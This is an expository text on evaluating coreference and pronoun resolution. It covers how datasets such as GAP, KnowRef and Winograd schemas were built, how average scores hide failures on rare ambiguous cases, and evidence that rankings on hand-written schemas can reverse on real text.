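1. The sentence had to be 9 to 33 words long.
2. It had to contain a single connective, such as "but" or "because", with a pronoun after it and none before it.
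3. Exactly two noun phrases had to come before the connective, and neither could appear again after it.
4. Both noun phrases had to refer to people.

About 100,000 sentences, or one in a thousand, passed the first three filters. The researchers then changed names where necessary so that both people had the same gender as the pronoun. For example, they replaced "Warren" with "Wanda" to produce the sentence "Wanda tries to apologize to Rose, but she refuses to accept."

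For the test set, six annotators read 2,000 of roughly 10,000 candidate sentences from Wikipedia and the subtitles. For each sentence, they could choose either name, "neither" or "unclear". A sentence stayed in only if at least five annotators chose the same name, which left 1,269. A program labelled the 7,455 training sentences, which came from Reddit. If the original mentioned James, Jessica and "she", the program recorded Jessica as the answer and then renamed James as Jane. An annotator who checked 100 of these sentences found that 86 had the correct label, 11 had the wrong one and 3 had no clear answer.

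Changing Warren to Wanda is a small edit, but it creates the ambiguity that the item tests. In the original, only Rose could be "she". Someone writing about two women might have put "but Rose refuses to accept" to avoid confusion. Almost every word of the item still comes from real text. *Solving the Challenge Set without Solving the Task* (Porada and Cheung, 2024) accordingly places KnowRef-60K, a larger successor made in a similar way, somewhere between attested and constructed examples.

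People got 92% right on a sample of 100 KnowRef items. Five existing resolvers scored between 49% and 60%, little better than guessing. These scores exclude sentences on which a resolver made no choice or linked the pronoun to both people. The best resolver was right on 35% of the sentences, wrong on 23% and undecided on 42%, so its 60% score covers only 58% of the test. The human score is also inflated, because nearly every annotator had already agreed on each sentence in the set.

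Editing restores some of the control that hand-written pairs provide. Because the names in KnowRef are interchangeable, the researchers could repeat the name-swapping test that Trichelair and colleagues had run on schemas. After training on KnowRef, BERT changed its answer in 69% of cases when the names were swapped. Adding a swapped copy of every training sentence raised this to 89% and BERT's accuracy on the ordinary test from 61% to 71%.

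A model may also have trained on mined sentences because, unlike new hand-written ones, they have already been published. In a later study, Emami and colleagues found that the KnowRef test items closely matched sentences in Wikipedia, which was part of BERT's training text. A copy of the original Warren sentence reveals the answer, because only Rose can be "she", whereas a copy of a schema does not. A model that had memorized the original could solve the edited version without understanding it, though nobody has shown that BERT did so.

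Emami and colleagues built KnowRef-60K to avoid this, taking 64,301 items from Reddit comments that were not in the usual training collections. On the KnowRef-60K test set, BERT scored 67.9% and RoBERTa scored 76.6%. BERT scored two points higher on items that resembled its training text, but RoBERTa did no better on them.

Xie, Kocijan and colleagues (2023) used editing to give GAP-style passages the twins they lack. For *Counter-GAP*, they searched 1,575 works of fiction for passages that fit the three GAP arrangements and contained exactly two men's names and two women's names. They made three more versions of each passage. One swapped the names within each gender, and the other two swapped the men and women, along with words such as "lady" and "gentleman". They preferred fiction because swapping genders in an encyclopedia can produce false history. Annotators labelled all four versions,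 and the researchers dropped a passage if the answer was not in the same position each time. They also removed passages about real people and balanced the genders of the originals. Of 2,585 passages, 1,002 remained.

### Literary passages edited for a contest

The organisers of the 2016 Winograd contest edited their material more freely. For the first round they used Pronoun Disambiguation Problems, which came mostly from fiction. In an example on the contest's website, Commonsense Reasoning, Babar the elephant needs new clothes. A rich old man sees that "he is longing for a fine suit", and the contestant must say who "he" is. The next sentence, "As he likes to make people happy, he gives him his wallet", has four more pronouns, so one passage can supply several problems.

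Davis and colleagues took 108 such problems from 66 passages. They changed the content and wording to make the passages clearer to readers who would not see the rest of the book. They renamed the characters so that nobody would recognise the source, and changed the gender of some pronouns and characters to create more possible antecedents. Most problems had two, but some had as many as five, so guessing would get about 44% right.

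The organisers tried 108 problems on 19 people and chose 60 for the contest, mainly those on which people had agreed. People's answers had matched the intended ones 91% of the time on all 108 problems and 96.75% of the time on the chosen 60. The second figure is higher because of the selection, and Davis and colleagues pointed out that it was not statistically sound. They also warned that the problems "are not representative of pronoun disambiguation generally", since they had chosen or written them to bring out particular abilities.

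This makes the problems a reasonable test for a contest. The sentences came from books, but an examiner has rewritten them, changed their characters and removed the ones that people found hard. We can learn little from them about how well a program would handle the books themselves.

### What later systems achieve

The early scores on GAP and KnowRef are now mainly of historical interest. Kocijan and colleagues report that by 2020 a resolver based on SpanBERT, a 2019 language model, had reached an F1 of 87.7 on the GAP test set. That is more than 20 points above the parallelism rule, so within two years resolvers could solve many of the examples that the rule could not.

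Porada and Cheung tested newer systems in 2024. They gave each system two candidates per item and used only the GAP items in which exactly one was right, which removed the "neither" cases. Their figures are therefore accuracies and can't be compared with the F1 scores above. Guessing would score 50%.

| System | GAP | KnowRef-60K |
|---|---|---|
| Maverick, a resolver trained on OntoNotes | 88% | 87% |
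| Llama 3.1 70B, a general language model | 77% | 73% |
| The two combined | 91% | 77% |

Maverick was not trained on either set but still got nearly nine in ten right. Llama 3.1 is from 2024 and well behind current models, so its scores are a poor guide to what general models can now do.

### Natural sentences in unnatural proportions

GAP takes its sentences from Wikipedia but changes the balance of masculine and feminine pronouns. Half the pronouns in GAP are feminine, compared with one in ten of those the search found. A system that resolves 80% of the masculine pronouns and 70% of the feminine ones would score 75% on a set balanced like GAP, but 79% on the contexts as the search found them. The first score gives both genders equal weight, while the second better reflects how often a reader of those contexts would meet an error.

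Balancing can also make a useful clue look weak. Pronouns in a Wikipedia article often refer to the person the article is about, so Webster and colleagues tried a rule that prefers a name from the article's title. It scored 70.6 on the test set, about four points above parallelism. They took this modest gain as a sign that their sampling had produced varied examples, but they had deliberately limited how many contexts mentioned the article's subject. The title would presumably be a better clue in ordinary Wikipedia text, so GAP would underestimate how well a system that relied on it would perform there.

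If researchers record the original proportions, they can correct for changes like these by giving some items more weight than others. But weighting cannot correct for kinds of items that the selection rules excluded entirely. GAP, for example, excludes "it" and pronouns that refer to phrases like "the nurse", so reweighting its items cannot show how a system handles them.

The size of a set mined from real text also doesn't show how common ambiguous pronouns are. Xie and colleagues found fewer than two suitable passages per book because their requirements were narrow, but novels contain far more ambiguous pronouns than that.

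### When readers disagree

All these projects removed sentences that people could not agree on, but they required different levels of agreement. GAP kept a context if two of three workers agreed. KnowRef required five of six annotators to choose the same name, which removed 731 of its 2,000 sentences, more than a third. Some of those were unintelligible, or their pronoun referred to neither person. Others may have become unclear only when the researchers changed a name, since the original writer could rely on gender to show which person the pronoun meant.

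It makes sense to remove such sentences, because nobody can mark a system's answer right or wrong if people can't agree on the correct one, and some disagreements are due to a bad item. But agreement also depends on who the readers are. In the tests for the 2016 contest, all 19 participants gave the intended answer to 42 of the 108 problems. When the three lowest scorers were excluded, the rest were unanimous on 54.

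Real text contains pronouns that careful readers cannot resolve, and sometimes the right response is to say so. A translator might ask the author, and a program extracting facts might leave a field blank. If a test includes only pronouns whose meaning readers agreed on, a system gets no credit for recognizing the unresolvable ones and can get full marks by always naming somebody.

*Correct-Detect* (Shore, Scheinberg and colleagues, 2025) tested this ability directly on 1,930 sentences that other researchers had made from templates. About half were clear and half ambiguous. "Matthew emailed Joshua because he wanted to ask a question" counts as clear. "The sister-in-law texted Amanda because she is moving abroad soon" counts as ambiguous, since either woman could be moving.

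| Who answered, and how | Clear sentences answered as expected | Ambiguous sentences recognised |
|---|---|---|
| People | 77% | 78% |
| GPT-4o, given only the question | 88% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, told it could answer "Ambiguous" | 42% | 83% |
| Llama 3.1, given only the question | 90% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1, told it could answer "Ambiguous" | 86% | 6% |
| Llama 3.1, told to reason through the ambiguity | 43% | 75% |
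| o3, told it could answer "Ambiguous" | 42% | 73% |

Given only the question, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 both did better than people on the clear sentences. On the ambiguous ones, Llama 3.1 nearly always named somebody, and GPT-4o did so about three-quarters of the time. Instructions that made the models notice ambiguity also made them see it where most people did not. OpenAI's o3, a model designed for step-by-step reasoning, had the same difficulty. None of the instructions produced high scores on both the clear and the ambiguous sentences.

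The comparison with people is less favourable to humans than it looks, because people answered on a five-point scale that included "probably". On a clear sentence, "probably Matthew" counted as correct, while on an ambiguous one any "probably" counted as recognising the ambiguity. Someone who hedged every answer could therefore do well on both. When Shore and colleagues required a definite answer on the clear sentences, the human score fell to 51%. The models in the table had to choose either a name or "Ambiguous", with no "probably" option.

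The models' own results do not depend on that comparison. GPT-4o's score on the clear sentences fell from 88% to 42% when it was allowed to call a sentence ambiguous, an option that would be unnecessary in a test with no ambiguous sentences. The sentences were built from templates and the models date from 2024 and 2025, so the size of the effect may be quite different for current models and real text.

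KnowRef's discarded sentences could be used to check whether a system expresses doubt where readers do, and whether its guesses are any better than theirs. Researchers could score the guesses where the original sentence named a man and a woman, because the pronoun's gender shows whom the writer meant, even if the annotators could not tell from the edited version.

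## Why can a high average score hide failure on rare cases?

A general corpus contains hard and easy cases in their natural proportions, so a system's average score on it is a fair estimate of how often the system will make mistakes on similar text. But the average doesn't show which cases the system gets wrong. Because ambiguous pronouns are rare, a system can get half of them wrong with little effect on its score.

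### The arithmetic of an average

Suppose we divide the target population into strata, such as ambiguous pronouns and everything else. Each stratum has a frequency *f*, which is its share of all cases, and the system has an accuracy *a* on it. The overall accuracy is then

overall accuracy = f₁a₁ + f₂a₂ + … + fₙaₙ

where the frequencies add up to 1. It follows that a stratum can never move the total by more than its own frequency. If ambiguous cases make up 2% of the population, a system that goes from getting all of them wrong to getting all of them right gains two points.

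This can put two systems in the wrong order for somebody who cares about the hard cases. Take two imaginary systems:

| | Share of cases | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary cases | 98% | 97% | 96% |
| Accuracy on ambiguous cases | 2% | 50% | 90% |
| Overall accuracy | 100% | 96.1% | 95.9% |
| Errors in 10,000 cases | | 394 | 412 |

System A's total is 0.98 × 97 + 0.02 × 50 = 96.06, and System B's is 0.98 × 96 + 0.02 × 90 = 95.88. A's one-point lead on the ordinary cases is worth 0.98 points overall, while B's 40-point lead on the ambiguous cases is worth only 0.8 points. A therefore scores higher overall, although it gets five times as many ambiguous cases wrong.

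The order also depends on how common ambiguous cases are in the corpus. The two systems tie when ambiguous cases make up one in 41, or about 2.4%. At 3%, B would come first, even though neither system had changed.

It is also impossible to work out a system's accuracy on ambiguous cases from its overall score alone. A system would score 96.06% if it got 98% of the ordinary cases right and all of the ambiguous ones wrong. It would get the same score if it got 96% of the ordinary cases and all of the ambiguous ones right.

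F1 behaves similarly, except that a system can reduce the weight of hard pronouns in its precision by leaving them unanswered. Baldwin (1997) explicitly designed a pronoun resolver to answer only when a single candidate stood out. It achieved more than 90% precision with a recall of 60% or better for some kinds of pronoun. This design is sensible for some uses, but the precision figure covers only the pronouns the program attempted to resolve.

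### Twenty items are not many

One remedy is to report the score on ambiguous cases separately, but a random test of 1,000 items will contain only about 20 of them if their true share is 2%. By chance, the number could easily be as low as 11 or as high as 29.

The usual 95% margin of error for an accuracy *a* measured on *n* items is roughly

margin = 1.96 × √(a(1 − a) ÷ n)

System A gets 10 of the 20 ambiguous items right, which gives a margin of error of 22 percentage points, so its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 72%. To reduce the margin to five points, the researchers would need about 385 ambiguous items. Because only 2% of all items are ambiguous, they would have to annotate about 19,000 random items to find that many.

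Twenty ambiguous items are enough to detect a very large difference. System B, at 90%, would almost always beat System A on them. The full 1,000 items are less useful for comparing overall scores, because the systems are only 0.2 points apart and each score has a margin of error of about 1.2 points. But twenty items can easily miss a smaller difference. If the true accuracies on ambiguous cases were 50% and 60%, and the systems' errors were independent, the better system would tie or lose in roughly three out of ten tests of this size.

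Dividing a test into small strata can also suggest failures that aren't there. If a system is right 90% of the time on every kind of case, and a test has 20 strata of 20 items each, the chance that at least one stratum shows an accuracy of 75% or less is more than half. A researcher who reports only the worst stratum will therefore usually report an apparent weakness that is due to chance.

### The keys to the cabinet

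The clearest measurements of a weakness behind a good average come from a different problem, subject-verb agreement, where nobody has to label the answers by hand. An English verb in the present tense agrees with its subject, so "key" takes "is" and "keys" takes "are". In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the noun nearest the verb is "cabinet", which is singular, so a program that matches the verb to the nearest noun will wrongly choose "is".

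Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, collected about 1.35 million sentences with present-tense verbs from Wikipedia. They had a program predict whether each verb would be singular or plural from the words before it. Because the verb in the original sentence supplies the answer, they were able to set aside 1.21 million sentences for testing. They said they needed that many to get a good variety of the less common constructions.

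The program was an LSTM, a type of neural network that reads a sentence one word at a time and keeps a record of what it has read. It was small even for 2016. After training on about 121,500 sentences, it made the wrong choice in only 0.83% of test cases.

When the last noun between subject and verb differed in number from the subject, as "cabinet" does, the error rate rose to 6.5% for singular subjects and 5.4% for plural ones. Linzen and colleagues also tested sentences in which every noun in between differed in number from the subject. With four such nouns, the program was wrong 17.6% of the time, which could not be guessed from the overall error rate of 0.83%.

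The network had still learned a good deal about which noun is the subject. When the last noun misleads, the nearest-noun rule gets every sentence wrong, while the network got about 6% wrong. More strikingly, a second network had an overall error rate of 4.2% even though it saw only the common nouns before the verb, in their original order. It had no verbs, prepositions or words like "that", so it had very little to go on in working out the structure of the sentence.

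The second network was right nearly 96% of the time overall, but when the last noun was misleading, it was wrong 46.4% of the time, which is close to guessing. The two networks were less than four points apart on the whole test and about 40 points apart on the misleading sentences. Such sentences can't have made up more than about 9% of the test, because otherwise the errors on them alone would have pushed the second network's overall error rate above 4.2%.

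Even a separate score for sentences with misleading nouns is an average over easier and harder cases. Linzen and colleagues looked at sentences with exactly one misleading noun and no other noun between the subject and the verb. The first network was wrong on 3.2% of those without a relative clause and 9.9% of those with a relative clause introduced by a word such as "that". When the writer had left that word out, as in "The landmarks this article lists here are also run-of-the-mill", the error rate was 25%.

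Strata can look harder than they are. The network did not get much worse when the gap between subject and verb grew to 15 words, as long as no other noun came in between, even though a long gap might seem hard for a program that reads word by word.

Linzen and colleagues also tested language models that had no special training on verbs. Their own small model made errors on only 6.78% of sentences overall, but it did worse than chance on the hardest ones. They then tested a much larger model from Google, which was among the best at the time. The full test would have taken 70 days, so they used 500 sentences for each number of misleading nouns. With just one misleading noun, Google's model was wrong 28.5% of the time.

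These models are ten years old and tiny by current standards, so their error rates do not indicate how well today's language models handle the same sentences. The study still shows that a program with almost no access to sentence structure could get about 96% on a test drawn from real text, because most real sentences do not require it.

### Hobbs and his 300 pronouns

Jerry Hobbs had met the same difficulty with pronouns forty years earlier. He tested his simple rules on continuous passages from an archaeology book, a novel by Arthur Hailey and an issue of *Newsweek*, using enough of each source to get 100 pronouns. Hirst, in *Traditional Approaches to Anaphora*, knew of nobody else in the field who had tested a language-understanding method this way on unrestricted real text.

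The rules found the right antecedent for 88.3% of the 300 pronouns, but Hirst points out that in many cases they succeeded because only one antecedent was available. According to Prolo (2006), in *Computational Approaches to Pronoun Resolution*, there was a real conflict between candidates for 132 of the 300, and the rules were right on 72% of those. Hobbs also tried adding selectional constraints, which are simple restrictions on what can go with what (for example, only a living thing can be hungry). This raised accuracy to 91.7% overall and to 81.8% on the 132 contested pronouns.

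From the second pair of figures we can work out where the errors were. An accuracy of 91.7% leaves 25 errors in 300, and 81.8% leaves 24 errors in 132. So the rules and constraints together made just one mistake on the 168 pronouns with no real competition. (The first pair does not quite add up, since 72% of 132 implies 37 errors and 88.3% of 300 implies only 35. Still, it puts essentially all the errors in the same place.)

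The easy pronouns raised the score by ten points even though these contested pronouns made up 44% of the sample. How rare a case is depends on what it is counted against. Ambiguous pronouns may be common among pronouns but still make up a small share of all the links in a corpus, where most of the other links connect one mention of a name to the next.

Having two possible antecedents also did not make a pronoun very hard to resolve. Rules that did not understand the text resolved nearly three-quarters of these pronouns, presumably because writers tend to put the antecedent where readers expect it. The rules failed on about one pronoun in eight of the whole sample, or one in twelve with the constraints added. The result for verbs was similar, since an extra noun between subject and verb did little harm unless it pointed to the wrong answer. The average score on a test of ambiguous pronouns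 will also be misleading, though less so, if the test mixes pronouns whose antecedents are in the expected place with pronouns whose antecedents are not.

Hobbs's figures come from a test that was easier in some ways than the task a program faces. He applied the rules by hand to sentences whose grammatical structure he took as given, whereas a program has to work out the structure and will sometimes get it wrong. He also left out uses of "it" that refer to nothing, as in "it is snowing". A program has to recognise those before it can ignore them.

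### Different texts, and errors that come in chains

Accuracy also depends on the kind of text. Walker (1989), in *Evaluating Discourse Processing Algorithms*, applied Hobbs's rules by hand to the novel and the magazine again, and found them right on 88 of 100 pronouns in the novel and 89 of 100 in the magazine. Walker then tried them on five typed conversations in which one person told another how to put together a plastic water pump. The only third-person pronoun in these conversations was "it", which occurred 81 times. The rules got 51 of these right, or 63%.

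Pooling the three sources would give an average of 81%, which does not match the score on any of them. That average would badly mislead someone who wanted a program to follow spoken or typed instructions, and a test on novels and magazines alone would mislead them even more.

Walker also noticed that one mistake can lead to others, which affects how far such percentages can be trusted. In one conversation, a speaker bets that "it's the stupid red thing" causing the trouble. The next two remarks are that the other person should take it out and that it is stuck. A program that picks the wrong object for the first "it" is likely to get the others wrong too. By Walker's count, such chains accounted for 22 of the 53 failures of Hobbs's rules.

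The margin-of-error formula above assumes that every item is a separate trial. If one mistake makes others more likely, 81 pronouns contain less information than 81 unrelated ones, and the true margin is wider than the formula gives. This is a particular problem for a general corpus, whose pronouns come from whole documents and often refer to the same few people.

Prolo also reports a real case in which the ranking of two methods reversed. Shalom Lappin and Herbert Leass wrote a resolver that gave each candidate antecedent points for features such as being the subject or appearing in the current sentence. They compared it with Hobbs's rules on 360 pronouns from computer manuals, keeping only pronouns with at least two candidates.

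| Where the antecedent was | Pronouns | Lappin and Leass's resolver | Hobbs's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the same sentence | 290 | 89% | 81% |
| In an earlier sentence | 70 | 74% | 87% |
| All pronouns | 360 | 86% | 82% |

The points system won overall because it did better when the antecedent was in the same sentence as the pronoun, which was true of four-fifths of the cases. On the rest, it was 13 percentage points behind. Some of that gap may be luck, since it amounts to about nine pronouns, and the system had scored 81% on similar pronouns in the material Lappin and Leass used to tune it. Even so, the overall result is no reason to prefer the points system for a text in which pronouns often refer back to an earlier sentence.

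### Pronouns inside OntoNotes

By the 2010s, researchers were ranking resolvers mainly by their average score on OntoNotes, and several suspected that these averages mostly reflected success with names. Webster and colleagues cite three earlier papers on this, including *Conundrums in Noun Phrase Coreference Resolution*, by Stoyanov, Gilbert and colleagues, and a 2013 paper by Greg Durrett and Dan Klein. According to their summary, high-scoring systems linked matching names well but did worse on pronouns and on phrases such as "the company". They also cite Durrett and Klein on the difficulty the best resolvers had with ambiguous pronouns that require knowledge of the world.

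To measure one part of the problem, Webster and colleagues then took the four resolvers they had tried on GAP and scored them on the OntoNotes test set, counting only links between a gendered pronoun and a name. The figures are F1 scores.

| Resolver | All such links | Masculine | Feminine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based, 2013 | 49.2 | 47.7 | 53.2 |
| Neural, 2015 | 64.2 | 64.3 | 63.9 |
| Neural, 2016 | 60.6 | 61.9 | 58.0 |
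| Neural, 2017 | 63.4 | 68.9 | 51.9 |

Webster and colleagues wanted to find out whether the resolvers had done badly on GAP only because they had never trained on Wikipedia, so they compared the GAP scores with scores on OntoNotes, the corpus the resolvers had trained on. Only the 2015 resolver did much better on OntoNotes, scoring 64.2 against 55.0 on GAP. The other three scored slightly lower on OntoNotes than on GAP. Unfamiliar text therefore did not fully explain the poor results, and Webster and colleagues suggested that the resolvers were highly tuned for names.

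The 2017 resolver was the strongest of the four on OntoNotes as a whole, but on these links the 2015 resolver was ahead by 0.8, a difference too small to matter. On feminine pronouns, however, the 2015 resolver was ahead by 12 points. That gap would barely affect the OntoNotes average, because fewer than a quarter of the gendered pronouns in the test set are feminine.

The feminine score in the 12-point gap covers 1,095 links, but they come from only 104 clusters, where a cluster is all the mentions of one person in a document. That is more than ten links per person, compared with about five for the masculine ones. If a resolver confuses one woman with somebody else, it may lose many links at once, as Hobbs's rules did in the pump conversations. For an ordinary percentage near 50, the margin of error would be three points with 1,095 independent items and nearly ten with 104. The margin for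 these links is probably somewhere between, so the gap is worth taking seriously, but its exact size is uncertain.

The scores also cover more than ambiguous pronouns. They include every link between a gendered pronoun and a name, even where the nearby text mentions only one person, and a resolver can miss a link because it failed to detect the name. The table is good evidence that systems people ranked by a single average were weak on pronouns, but it does not show how much of that weakness was due to ambiguity.

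Later resolvers are much better, as Maverick's 88% on GAP suggests. But we can't tell from a rising average which cases account for the rise. Lu and Ng (2020) observed in *Conundrums in Entity Coreference Resolution* that despite significant progress in recent years, what had improved was still poorly understood.

### Should a rare case count for more?

One could reasonably object that if ambiguous cases make up 2% of real text, they should count for 2% of the score, and System A is the better system because its users will meet fewer errors. On this view, the average hides nothing, and people who want rare cases to count for more are asking for a worse product.

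The objection is correct if every error does the same amount of harm. If not, we need to include the cost of an error, *c*, in the sum:

total cost = f₁(1 − a₁)c₁ + f₂(1 − a₂)c₂ + … + fₙ(1 − aₙ)cₙ

Suppose an error on an ordinary case does 1 unit of harm and an error on an ambiguous case does *c* units. Over 10,000 cases, System A's errors do 294 + 100*c* units of harm and System B's do 392 + 20*c*. System B is therefore the better choice if an ambiguous error does more than about 1.23 times as much harm as an ordinary one.

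This is a low bar for pronouns that refer to people. Suppose a program is extracting facts from Wikipedia. If it fails to link two mentions of the same name, it will often just miss a fact or file it under a duplicate entry that somebody can later merge. If it links the "she" in the curling sentence to Motohashi, it records that Motohashi spent her junior days in Kitami, which is a false statement about a real person with nothing to mark it as doubtful. A mistake about the councilmen and the demonstrators would change who was afraid of violence. *Toward Gender-Inclusive Coreference Resolution* (Cao and Daumé, 2019) argues that resolving mentions of people always involves making inferences about them, and that biases in these systems can harm the people concerned, including trans and non-binary people. If a system regularly misreads mentions of certain people, the error is common for them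 even if people like them rarely appear in the corpus.

Ambiguous pronouns can also be rare among all pronouns but still appear in most documents. Suppose that 2% of pronouns are ambiguous and that an article contains 50 pronouns. If the ambiguous ones are scattered at random, about 64% of articles will have at least one. System A will misread at least one ambiguous pronoun in roughly 40% of articles, and System B in roughly 10%.

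Some rare errors do little harm. A program that writes "the keys is on the table" gets a rare and difficult construction wrong, but readers will still understand the sentence. How much weight each kind of error should get depends on what people will use the system for, which a benchmark's designers often don't know. But they can publish the score and the number of items for each stratum, so that users can weight the scores by how often each kind of case occurs in their own use and how much harm an error would do.

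Separate scores are still open to the fair objection that any system will look bad on some group of cases if a critic tries enough of them. The agreement study by Linzen and colleagues answers this well, partly because it was large and partly because they had a reason for dividing the cases as they did before they looked at the errors. Experiments had already found that people sometimes make the verb agree with the wrong noun, and the researchers could expect a program that ignored sentence structure to do the same. There is a similar reason to score ambiguous pronouns separately, since Hobbs had noted in the 1970s that his rules would not be enough for them.

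## Does success on hand-written schemas carry over to real text?

Researchers need many ambiguous pronouns to score them separately, and a general corpus contains few. Schemas are the obvious substitute, because every schema contains an ambiguous pronoun. But people who report a schema score usually want to know how a system will handle the pronouns in ordinary documents, and the score helps them only if performance on schemas carries over to those documents.

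### The challenge set assumption

A challenge set is a test set made up of deliberately difficult cases of a wider task. Researchers often treat schemas as a challenge set for pronoun resolution, and Porada and Cheung spelled out what this use takes for granted. Let U(A, C) be the accuracy of system A on a challenge set C, and U(A, D) its accuracy on D, another test of the same task. The assumption is that, for any two systems A and B,

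if U(A, C) > U(B, C), then U(A, D) > U(B, D).

The assumption is that if one system beats another on the hard cases, it will also beat it on the wider task. This concerns only their ranking, so both systems may score much higher on the wider task than on the hard cases.

A student who can solve the hardest problems in a textbook can normally solve the easy ones, so we rarely check. Kocijan and colleagues used similar reasoning when they described the schemas as a test for programs said to have solved pronoun resolution.

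We can infer that a student who solves hard problems can also solve easy ones, because the hard problems require the same skills and more. But schemas don't test some of the skills that real text requires. Their writers remove gender and number as clues, so a program that ignores both does no worse. A schema is also only a sentence or two long, so the program never has to keep track of a person over several paragraphs. A system could be very good at working out why a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase and still make mistakes about whether "they" can refer to one person. Another system might have the opposite strengths, in which case the two would swap ranks when the test changed.

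### Eleven tests in one format

To find out whether this happens, Porada and Cheung put 11 sets of English pronoun problems into the same form. They class six of the sets as attested:

- OntoNotes
- OntoGUM, which follows the OntoNotes guidelines but adds material such as web forums and video blogs
- PreCo, which consists of passages from English exams
- ARRAU, which contains news and spoken conversation
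- GAP
- the literary problems from the 2016 Winograd contest, although the contest's organisers had edited these heavily

The other five are schemas or resemble them: WSC273, a version of the schemas from SuperGLUE (a popular collection of language tests), the pairs that Rahman and Ng's students wrote, the WinoGrande items about people, and KnowRef-60K.

Every item has a passage, a pronoun and two candidates, one of them correct. Schemas already fit this form. For the general corpora, Porada and Cheung used a fixed list of pronouns, including "she", "it", "their" and "those". They took each occurrence of these pronouns together with its sentence and the two before it. They kept the pronoun if this passage contained exactly one noun phrase referring to the same person or thing as the pronoun, and at least one expression referring to something else. If there were several wrong candidates, they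 picked one at random.

Many of the resulting items are not ambiguous. One from ARRAU reads, "If you want to wear make-up, use it sparingly", and the candidates for "it" are "make-up" and "you". English grammar alone rules out "you". The corpora therefore represent the wider task of resolving pronouns, including easy ones, and the assumption is about that wider task. Among the attested sets, only GAP and the contest problems consist of pronouns chosen for their ambiguity.

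### Against a rule-based system, the assumption held

Porada and Cheung began with dcoref, a Stanford resolver that applies ten groups of hand-written rules in turn, such as linking identical names and checking that gender and number agree. It does not learn from annotated examples. They compared it with the version of Meta's Llama 3.1 that has 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They tried four prompts from earlier papers, each with instructions but no solved examples.

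Llama generally beat dcoref on both the schemas and the attested pronouns, as the assumption predicts. So did language models from two other families, OLMo and Mistral. The exceptions were the contest problems, only 33 of which fitted the format, and a prompt that asked the model to mark up every expression in the passage, which gave erratic scores.

A model could beat dcoref and still have low accuracy, though. Accuracy was close to chance on OntoNotes, OntoGUM, PreCo and ARRAU with one prompt, which required the model to write out its answer in its own words instead of choosing between two marked candidates. Porada and Cheung suggest that the model had trouble producing the exact expression the annotators had marked.

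### Against a supervised resolver, it failed

They then compared Maverick, a leading supervised resolver trained on OntoNotes, with the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. They gave Llama 32 solved examples before each question and took the candidate to which it assigned the higher probability as its answer. The table leaves out the contest problems because there were so few. Its last column gives results for the two systems combined.

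| Test | Items | Maverick | Llama 3.1 70B | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OntoNotes | 1,642 | 96% | 87% | 93% |
| PreCo | 2,248 | 94% | 88% | 95% |
| OntoGUM | 236 | 90% | 84% | 90% |
| ARRAU | 411 | 90% | 87% | 91% |
| GAP | 832 | 88% | 77% | 91% |
| KnowRef-60K | 3,061 | 87% | 73% | 77% |
| Rahman and Ng's pairs | 558 | 78% | 82% | 85% |
| SuperGLUE schemas | 146 | 73% | 77% | 79% |
| WSC273 | 180 | 71% | 82% | 84% |
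| WinoGrande, people only | 209 | 60% | 80% | 81% |

Llama did better than Maverick on all four hand-written sets but worse on all five sets drawn from real text. Someone who chose Llama for its 11-point lead on the original schemas and used it on text like PreCo's would get 12 errors in every hundred pronouns, compared with 6 for Maverick.

Some of these gaps could be due to chance. If we treat the two systems' errors as independent, the margin of error on the difference is about six points for OntoGUM, as large as the gap. The gaps on ARRAU, the SuperGLUE schemas and the students' pairs are also within their margins. But Maverick's leads on OntoNotes, PreCo and GAP are far too large to be chance, and so is Llama's 20-point lead on WinoGrande. Llama's lead on WSC273 is a little outside its nine-point margin. The reversal appears even if we count only these five sets.

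The belief that hand-written schemas are harder than real text was correct for both systems. Maverick averaged 91.6% on the five attested sets and 70.5% on the four hand-written ones, while Llama averaged 84.6% and 80.3%. The ranking still reversed, because Maverick's average was about 21 points lower on the hand-written sets and Llama's only about four.

KnowRef-60K is the exception among the schema-like sets, since Maverick beat Llama on it by 14 points. Porada and Cheung suggest that it behaves like real text because it is real text with the names changed. If so, the two systems' relative performance depends less on whether a pronoun is ambiguous than on whether somebody wrote the sentence as a puzzle. The GAP results also suggest this, since GAP's pronouns are ambiguous too, and Maverick's lead was larger there than on the corpora full of easy cases.

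### Gender, number and substitution

Porada and Cheung tested one possible cause. A language model that does well on schemas might ignore gender and number, which matter in real text but never help with a schema. The ARRAU corpus records these features for each expression, so the researchers added them to Llama's prompt in plain sentences, such as one stating that the grammatical gender of "Jim" is male.

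Adding information about the expressions to the prompt made almost no difference. On 179 items that Porada and Cheung had set aside for development, Llama scored 86% without help, 87% when told the genders and 85% when told which expressions were singular or plural, where one point is about two items. Telling it whether each candidate was a person, an organisation or a place left the score at 86%, and giving the distance between the expressions lowered it to 84%. Llama scored 99% when the prompt included the correct answer, so it could use information given there. Presumably it already knew that Jim was male, and its mistakes had some other source.

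The results on GAP and KnowRef-60K support this conclusion. Gender and number cannot distinguish the candidates in either set, so Maverick's large leads there can't come from using those cues better.

Porada and Cheung offer another explanation, which they did not test. In a schema, the right antecedent is the one that makes the more sensible sentence when it replaces the pronoun. People are more likely to write "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because the trophy is too big" than the same sentence with "the suitcase is too big". Language models are trained to predict which words are likely to come next, so schemas may suit them unusually well.

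In real text, substitution does not always pick out the antecedent. One sample GAP item in Porada and Cheung lists a painter's royal sitters, first Edward VII and then "Czar Nicholas II of Russia and his wife Alexandra". Both men had wives named Alexandra. Replacing "his" with either man's name gives a sensible and even true phrase, and only the word order shows that the wife is the Czar's. To test the explanation, researchers could sort real pronouns by whether substitution gives the right answer, then check whether a language model's errors fall mainly where it doesn't.

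### Different mistakes

The combined system uses Maverick's answer if Maverick links the pronoun's antecedent to more than one other expression in the document, and Llama's answer otherwise. Porada and Cheung chose this rule because supervised resolvers do well with people and things a text mentions often, while prompted language models do better with those it mentions only once or twice.

The combination beat both of its component systems on seven of the ten sets in the table and tied with Maverick on OntoGUM. If one system's mistakes were a subset of the other's, choosing between their answers could never beat the better system. Each system therefore got some pronouns right that the other got wrong, which a single ranking doesn't show.

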